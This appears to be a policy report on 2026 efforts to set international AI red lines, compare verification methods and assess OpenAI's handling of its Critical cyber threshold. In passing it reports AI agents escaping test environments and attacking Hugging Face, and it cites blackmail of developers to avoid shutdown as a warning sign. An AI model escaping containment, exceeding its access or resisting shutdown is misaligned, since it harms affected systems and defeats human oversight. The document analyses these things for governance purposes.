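The Lima principle is narrow but clear enough to need no numerical threshold. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance, and neither seems likely to open its nuclear command systems to the other's inspectors. The principle probably works mainly because neither country wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway.

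The two governments turned to AI incidents in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The next meeting was to take place by November. The White House also announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.)

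Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese bank's servers during a test and took nothing. The Chinese government would want to know at once that this was an accident, but the American government might not consider it serious enough to report. A shared list of incidents that require a call would settle this, and such a list would be a modest kind of threshold that is much easier to negotiate than a ban.

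On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Anyone who wants to hold either government to the agreement therefore has to rely on Bessent's account.

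Bessent's account also leaves the scope uncertain. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he also said AI should not independently authorise major military operations, which is much narrower than "any military decisions". Warships, for example, carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. Read literally, the broader wording could forbid this automatic mode, while the narrower wording would allow it but require the governments to decide which operations are major. TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

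The word "involved" also sets a weak requirement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding, but warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions stay with people. A commander who approves 200 targets an hour is involved in every decision, but has 18 seconds for each. A usable rule would have to specify what the commander must know and how much time he must be given to refuse.

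Treaties on military AI are hard to negotiate. UN discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2013. Interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, the researcher Renata Dwan traces them to a report by a UN human rights expert who feared that such weapons would strike civilians. Thirteen years later, there is still no binding treaty, and the interview covers a recent setback in efforts to negotiate one. The Shenzhen understanding is a useful sign that both presidents accept the general idea, but the details have held up the negotiations on autonomous weapons.

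The US government's wider position on AI makes a global treaty unlikely for now. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching. His government still accepted the dialogue and the incident channel, so it seems to object much less to arrangements with China alone.

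Since the Bletchley summit, Chinese officials have called for AI to stay under human control, and Xi Jinping has called for a global framework based on consensus. But China has not signed the two main declarations on frontier AI from the autumn of 2026, and it has not publicly proposed a capability threshold that would bind its own developers.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The first of those declarations came on 21 September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched an appeal at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text. The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems.

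Accounts of who signed differ partly because they count different things. The Finnish president's page, dated 21 September, lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list also includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on it. Other leaders could still endorse the call, so any count applies only to its date.

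The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most original request was that UN members "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

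This seems like a light commitment, since the institution would call the states together only when a model reached a threshold, and a meeting is about the lightest consequence possible. But a meeting could still be useful. If the institution had existed in April 2026, governments could have heard the test results for Claude Mythos Preview together, instead of some of them learning from the news that a model could take over a small company's network. They could then have discussed whether to ask for a delay.

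The meeting would have depended on details that the call does not specify: the thresholds, who would measure them, and whether a developer's home government could object to a meeting.

News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA can inspect nuclear sites because states have signed agreements allowing it, and it can report violations to the UN Security Council. A body that only convened states would have neither power. Negotiators could add inspections later, but this would probably need a treaty that the United States and China were willing to join.

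AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He believes governments have lost control of the companies and that the technology is not the problem. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws on AI and hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

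He is right that existing law could do more, and quickly, but it is less clear that prosecutors could rely on it. Hacking laws usually require intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. European and American enforcement also would not reach a Chinese developer that published a dangerous model from China. Governments can keep enforcing existing laws while they negotiate.

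### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted leaders and company heads for what he named the Paris Call, which is separate from the statement from the 2025 Paris summit. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

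Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories on 10 November. Her count included the Japanese developer Sakana AI but not Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone. She reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent took part in the discussions. Only five governments appear on both the Dutch list and the September list for the Finnish-Norwegian call. Together, the two declarations had support from 24 countries, but not from the United States or China, where companies build most frontier models.

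The signatories of the Paris Call promise to establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promise to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. The Call sets no threshold, but a standard format could help states agree on one later, because they cannot do so while their institutes report different kinds of scores.

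In one of the more specific promises, the developers committed to having mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The promise therefore covers models before release, and it would have applied to the tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped. The text has no rule for when a company must use these mechanisms, so a company could build one, ignore every warning and still technically keep its promise.

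Other passages contain many exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that allows no outside evaluation could argue that this is its existing arrangement. They acknowledge the danger that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models, but promise no particular remedy. The signatories agree to share information about serious incidents and to explore whether a mechanism for this would help.

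Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, the French AI safety organisation that co-leads the *Global Call*, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The text largely supports this criticism. It commits companies to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but most of the signatory countries have no binding standards for frontier models, and the declaration itself sets no penalty. Its best feature is that governments and developers signed the same list of dangers, which makes it harder for either to dismiss those dangers later.

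### The White House accord

The American government has preferred an agreement with companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force.

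Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They would also announce by then how they planned to monitor their models and keep them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum internal standards in place and would aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

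These are the firmest dates in any of the voluntary commitments. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but will find it harder to judge whether the audit is meaningful, because the company picks the auditor and writes the internal standards. The accord has no common threshold at which a company must hold back a model, and it includes no foreign developer. If Congress or the administration made it binding and added such a threshold, it could become the American half of an international agreement.

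### Appeals and institutions at the United Nations

UN officials have called for more than UN members have agreed to. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on what AI should never be permitted to do. He addressed his call to the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI system is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off.

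Türk's test is one of the simplest proposed. A regulator could apply the first half without a benchmark, and OpenAI's agents would have failed it in July. But the test is a poor threshold for preventing harm, because it flags a dangerous system only after the system has escaped. It could also flag a weak agent that escaped through a badly configured network. Türk's office cannot impose a red line on anyone, so the governments he addressed would have to adopt his proposal.

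In 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that could help prepare an agreement. An independent scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence on AI, and a yearly dialogue lets governments discuss it. Neither can set a binding rule, and both deal only with civilian AI, so the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is outside their scope. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel released a brief in September on AI safety and loss of human control. It would be useful for the panel to assess next which tests are reliable enough to base a threshold on, because governments that distrust each other's institutes may accept its judgement.

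Developing countries will have a large say in the dialogue. Goldberg notes in the introduction to the interview with Dwan that governments in the global South see the risks differently from the few countries that lead in AI. Governments in the global South would be reluctant to vote for a red line that seemed to protect the lead of American and Chinese companies, which is probably why the Finnish-Norwegian call twice mentions access for all regions.

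### The commitments compared

The table runs from binding law to spoken understanding.

| Commitment and legal force | What it forbids or requires | Threshold | Test | Party bound | Check on compliance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices (law) | No social scoring, harmful manipulation and other listed uses | Some bans require significant harm | None before release | Companies and public bodies active in the EU | National authorities | Fines of up to 7% of turnover |
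| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (law) | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | 10^25 operations triggers duties; developers set the level of danger | Mostly the developer's own | Developers that supply models in the EU | AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; possible withdrawal |
| Council of Europe convention (treaty) | States must consider bans on some uses | None | Left to each state | States that ratify | Reports to the other parties | None specified |
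| Lima principle, 2024 (political) | No AI control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Absolute | None | United States and China | None | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 (political) | Work on thresholds for severe risk | Never agreed | None | 27 countries and the EU | None | None |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 2026 (political) | Testing by companies; exploring a new institution | Mentioned but undefined | Independent evaluation, with no method given | Signatories, politically | None yet | A meeting of states |
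| Paris Call, 2026 (political) | Off switches, disclosure and shared evaluation | None | Common methods still to come | Nine governments and nine companies | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | None |
| Seoul company pledges, 2024 (voluntary) | No model whose risk stays intolerable | Set by each company | The company's own | 16 companies at first | Published policies | The company stops, by its own decision |
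| White House accord, 2026 (voluntary) | Internal controls and audits | None | Internal standards due in January 2027 | Six American companies | Auditor hired by the company; board committee | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 (spoken) | No military decisions without human involvement | Any decision, or only major operations | None | United States and China | None | None |

Only the EU's rules have both an outside enforcer and a penalty, and their bans apply to uses of AI rather than capabilities. The companies' Seoul pledges come closest to a complete red line on capabilities because they include a prohibition, a threshold and a consequence, but each company controls all three.

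### The deadline at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not announced an agreement that would meet the campaign's deadline. Ministers from several EU countries met on 1 December and were still calling for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate one. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models.

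On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation in Britain published principles for the responsible development of AI at a gathering of the major AI companies. Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026) reports that the King hosted the gathering. The principles come from a private foundation and do not bind governments.

The *Global Call*'s more modest goals for the same deadline include a joint statement by ministers that launches treaty talks. The Finnish-Norwegian call, a joint statement by willing leaders that mentions thresholds and verification, comes closest. But it falls short of even that goal because it does not use the term "red lines" or name anything AI must never do, and the leaders asked UN members only to explore an institution.

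UN Secretary-General António Guterres appears to have a later deadline in mind. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in late November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would mean the end of 2027.

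## How compliance could be checked and what would follow a breach

A global framework like the one Guterres wants would need a way for governments to check one another's compliance. None of the understandings between the United States and China provides for such checks.

Inspectors need different information for different red lines. For a line on weapons or cyberattacks, they mainly need to know what a model can do. For one on self-improvement, they mainly need to know how the developer trained the model, including who authorised the work and how much of it AI systems did. For one on self-replication, they also need to know where models are running. For a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, they would need to know how officers use a system inside a command post.

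*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with confidential declarations, in which companies would report which large computing clusters they own and what they run on them. A verifier would then have to confirm that the reported work happened as described and followed the rules, that the reported clusters ran no other large jobs, and that nobody has an unreported cluster. A government that wants to cheat will evade whichever check is weakest, so if inspectors would catch a false report 90% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, it will hide a data centre.

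These methods are meant for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so most of the methods would miss a small group misusing a stolen model.

### Testing another country's models

National institutes already evaluate models for developers that agree to it. Evaluation is harder between rival states, because the developer fears that the testers will steal the model and the testers fear that the developer has given them a weaker one.

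Some chips have a security feature called confidential computing that could help with both problems. The developer supplies an encrypted model, and the testers supply encrypted questions. Only a program that both sides have examined can read them, and the chip adds a digital signature to show that this program produced the result. Testers could use the same feature to confirm that the model in service is the one they examined. The AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

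A state could defeat the method by breaking the chip's protections. Baker and colleagues cite a report by the chipmaker Intel that counts 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this type from Intel and its rival AMD. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), also doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

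### Records and measurements from data centres

To check how a developer trained a model, a verifier can ask for the training records, including copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier then reruns random segments of the training on a trusted computer and checks whether the results match the records. If 5% of the recorded segments are false, checking 60 random segments would catch at least one false one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). However, a developer might be able to fabricate records that pass, and researchers have only partial defences against this.

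Honest records of one training run also do not rule out a second, secret one. Power meters and other sensors can show how hard a cluster worked, and the verifier can compare this with the work the developer declared. But if the measurements for a cluster of 100,000 chips are accurate only to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about that size, in different places, could together carry out a large training run.

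Devices that sample the data passing between chips would reveal more, and counters built into the chips could reveal the most. The H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed its counters for debugging, so an owner could probably tamper with them (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's activity with 95% accuracy when the cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

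Ansari examined 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Secure counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one option, a secure processor in a tamper-resistant box that engineers could attach to existing chips. They think one version could be ready in under two years. Ansari also argues that the equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. The IAEA applies a similar standard when it inspects nuclear sites.

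### Inspections and hidden data centres

Inspectors could start work now if governments let them in. They would count the chips in each declared data centre, install cameras to detect whether anyone moves them, and check that safeguards are running. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often make up for missing technology. A government that wanted to cheat would let inspectors into its declared data centres and build an undeclared one elsewhere.

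*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape outside notice. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In one study, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner deliberately conceals it.

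A rough calculation shows what such sites could do. Assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

days of training = total operations ÷ (chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

A hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and one with 1,000 chips would pass it in a little over nine months. A stricter limit would be even harder to police. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. A shipping container of chips could break that limit in under ten months.

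Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips rather than search for buildings. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A chip could also show its rough location by answering signals from known servers, because a reply cannot travel faster than light and so its delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this location check would cost less than $1 million over several years.

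The chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Hundreds of people usually work on a leading model, and any of them might disclose a breach. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. Verifiers could interview staff about possible breaches and offer whistleblowers anonymity, money and regular private meetings. These methods need no new technology and can reveal almost any kind of breach.

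If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. A government hiding a breach would therefore use a small, carefully vetted team and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues expect automation to make keeping the secret easier, because AI systems will replace some of the people who might have reported the breach.

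Checking compliance is a particular concern for red lines on self-improvement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how governments could check that limits on AI research are being followed. Testing new ideas takes computing power, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors would have fairly few places and people to watch. But the paper also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, and a secret project might then need hardly any of those people.

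Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the monitored state's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may refuse to publish evidence that would expose a source, and other governments may suspect it of inventing what it does publish.

| Method | Red lines it can serve | Available today |
|---|---|---|
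| Outside evaluations | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, ability to self-replicate | Yes, with the developer's consent; unproven between rival states |
| Training records and re-running | Self-improvement and other rules on training | Mostly in development |
| Power and network measurements | Secret training on known computers | Only for rough estimates |
| Inspections and cameras | Containment, safeguards, location of chips | Yes, if the host government agrees |
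| Tracking chips | Any line that a hidden cluster could break | Partly |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | All, including deception of regulators | Yes, but of uncertain reliability |
| Intelligence | All, including military uses | Yes, but hard to share |

More effective ways of checking compliance also reveal more about the inspected country. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives the example of a computing cluster shared by commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, where an inspector checking training runs could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computers in a crisis. The article argues that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country see what information leaves the site. Nobody has shown that such equipment would work against a determined government.

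*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to develop verification methods that both countries would trust. The history of nuclear testing suggests that such joint work should begin before any agreement.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. War on the Rocks points out that each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

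In July 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a clear number, but the parties had to measure it from thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists estimated an explosion's power, or yield, from the strength of the waves it sent through the earth:

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

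The value of *a* depends on the rock beneath the test site. American scientists knew the value well for their own site in Nevada, where the rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so the same explosion produced a magnitude about 0.35 higher. Without a correction, a legal 150-kiloton test there would look like one of about 440 kilotons. Even a correction too small by 0.1 would make it look like 204 kilotons.

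The Americans applied a correction, but experts disagreed about its size. Officials put the remaining uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a test at the 150-kiloton limit could appear as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely" violation, but many seismologists outside the government disagreed. Two years later the CIA changed its method and reduced its estimates by about a fifth, which would have lowered an estimate of 180 kilotons, apparently a clear breach, to 144, within the limit.

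The negotiators had foreseen the problem. The 1974 treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the true yields of some past tests, which would have settled the value of *a*. But they were to exchange this information only on ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because of doubts about verification that the data would have reduced. Both governments said they would respect the limit anyway.

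In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the scientists used the wave's speed to estimate the yield to within about 30%. A new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in June 1990, gave each side the right to take such measurements at the other's tests if they were planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed and after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

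An AI agreement would have similar trouble with a numerical threshold, because capability tests also have large errors. Governments could follow the 1988 example by having their institutes test the same model and compare scores before signing. An open-weight model would be ideal, since neither side would have to reveal a secret. In 1974 the parties also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be a reason for consultation and not a violation. A similar allowance would suit a red line on cyberattacks, where a model could score just above the threshold by chance, but it would make less sense for a model that has escaped.

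### Two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but nobody had the right to inspect the site. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

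Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Biological facilities are hard to inspect because, as War on the Rocks notes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The governments also argued over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. AI poses some of the same difficulties, since a model or data centre can serve both legitimate and forbidden purposes.

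The Chemical Weapons Convention gave OPCW inspectors access to declared stockpiles and to parts of the chemical industry. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not, although no member has done so.

Inspectors did not prevent all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and declared and surrendered its weapons, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, years after the attacks. Still, the investigators established who was responsible, which nobody did officially for Sverdlovsk in 1979. An AI agreement without inspectors would probably share the weaknesses of the biological convention. Self-reporting, which most existing AI rules rely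 on, would not have exposed the Soviet programme.

### Responding to a breach

The first evidence of a breach will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring of the activity. If doubts remain, it could ask for a temporary shutdown of the computers involved or impose a partial penalty. These options would have helped in 1984, when American officials could do little about their doubts beyond making them public.

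An incident notice is the lightest consequence of a breach, and a government can only give one if it knows what has happened. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on when to tell each other. A duty to report also helps other countries judge whether a government was responsible for a company's breach. A government that reports the breach promptly was probably not behind it, but if an outside inspector finds it first, other countries have reason to suspect that the government was hiding it.

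The next step is consultation. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity experts from both countries review each incident afterwards. They could meet through the planned incident channel, and the institution that Finland and Norway proposed could hold similar reviews for a larger group. A powerful state can refuse to attend, but by doing so it gives up its chance to explain itself.

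Suspending a model or withdrawing a developer's licence would do more to stop the danger, but only the developer's own government can order this inside its territory. The US could make an American company switch off a model, and China could do the same to a Chinese company, but neither can give orders to the other. Some engineers propose chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence, so that an international body could switch off a cluster remotely. Ansari expects many states to reject this because it would give a foreign power control over their computers. Splitting the authority among several countries might make it more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details.

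Other countries can close their markets, as the Beijing signatories proposed and as EU law already allows for individual models. However, governments might hesitate to cut off a model that their own hospitals and banks depend on.

Sanctions are the heaviest peaceful penalty and the hardest to use against a great power. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council measure against themselves, but individual governments can act without the council. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China for reasons unrelated to any red line, so threatening such restrictions over a breach deters less. China can respond by restricting exports of rare earths that foreign manufacturers need. After a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in England in 2018, Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. Russia denied responsibility and faced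 no penalty from the Security Council.

The strongest restraint on a great power is probably the expectation that, if it cheats, its rival will stop complying too. This works only if the rival finds out in time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can pass the frozen frontier and the less time the other has to respond. Under one set of assumptions, the agreement remains workable until about month 25 if both sides also do matched safety research that each can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32. The exact months depend heavily on the assumptions, but the general point is sound. Sixteen years of argument about how to measure nuclear tests did limited damage, but an AI agreement would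 be out of date long before a dispute of that length ended.

Retaliation is also a poor remedy for loss of control. If an American developer lets a dangerous system escape, China gains nothing by running the same risk. It would be better off helping to find the copies, so an agreement should oblige the parties to assist one another before they consider penalties. The parties could also withhold benefits from a violator. Baker and colleagues mention access to shared AI models, though losing it would matter far more to a small country than to the two that build most of the models.

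### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these consequences depend on someone being able to switch the model off, which is impossible once its weights are public. Copies may run on a few chips in an office, where the methods for monitoring large data centres would not detect them. Punishing the developer might still deter other developers.

Enforcing a red line at release means stopping an open-weight model before it is published, which only the developer's home government can reliably do. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an agreement without China would have no reliable way to stop them from publishing their models. The same could be true of American developers if the United States stayed out.

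Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach its level of cyber skill, in April, a four-month gap might put open-weight models at that level around August. The estimate describes general ability, so the gap for any particular skill could be longer or shorter. But it suggests that holding back a closed model delays the spread of its capabilities by only a few months unless the same rule applies to open-weight developers.

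When a closed model crosses a threshold, governments learn that open-weight models may soon do the same. They could use the months before that happens to send the relevant test to every open-weight developer on their territory and require a result before the developer publishes its next model. The test would have to be quick. The laboratory trial of novices took six months to report its results, and an open-weight model might have caught up by then.

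The consequences for a model that fails a test should depend on how fast defenders can prepare. Software companies can repair many flaws within months, so a delay like the one proposed in London may be enough for a model that fails a test on cyberattacks. Vaccines and DNA order screening take longer to put in place, so a model that fails a test on biological weapons might have to stay closed for years.

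## What AI companies did when they reached their own thresholds

Nobody knows how a government would behave if an agreement required it to keep a valuable model closed for years. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, whose safety frameworks are light commitments they made to themselves. In 2026, OpenAI reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks in its framework, and Anthropic dropped one of the most demanding promises in its own.

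### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* treats this rule as a red line that the company has already begun to put into practice.

This rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. In the same April 2025 text, OpenAI also accepted a stronger duty to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while the model is still in development. But the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI seems to have meant to do so in time, since it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

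Everyone who decides whether a model has reached a threshold works for OpenAI or sits on its board. A group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI had also changed the rule once before. Under the first version, from December 2023, it scored a model's risk after taking safeguards into account. It could continue developing only models that scored High or lower, and could release only those that scored Medium or lower. The 2025 version replaced these scores with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. It is hard to tell whether this loosened the rule, because OpenAI made the scores and also makes the judgement. But the revision clearly weakened the limit on self-replication, which OpenAI moved from a category with its own thresholds to a list of subjects for further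 research.

### From suspicion to release in four weeks

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and continued other work on it.

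OpenAI had already slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It later attributed the two-week pause to the attack alone, so the threshold may have stopped less work than the August statement suggests.

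On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first making its suspicion public.

OpenAI limited access to the full model. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing code to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers got access for such work first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also block ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, some of them unrelated to cybersecurity.

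### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI probably complied with the letter of its framework, though partly because the letter allowed so much.

On 7 August OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that the halt did not apply. The framework also requires extra safeguards while the company develops any model it forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI introduced such safeguards and paused the work that lacked them, which seems consistent with that requirement.

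The restart on 28 August is harder to judge. If a suspected Critical model was enough to trigger the halt, OpenAI could resume only once it had specified its safeguards. The company put new requirements in place before restarting, but it published its fullest description of what a Critical model needs on 1 September, in the same announcement in which it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. That description requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model against well-protected critical systems, and to detect and contain dangerous actions by the model "rapidly", but it gives no figure for either requirement.

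OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI's September announcement linked to the April 2025 version as the one it had applied. OpenAI had not promised the update, but it would have given outsiders a standard to check before they learned the result.

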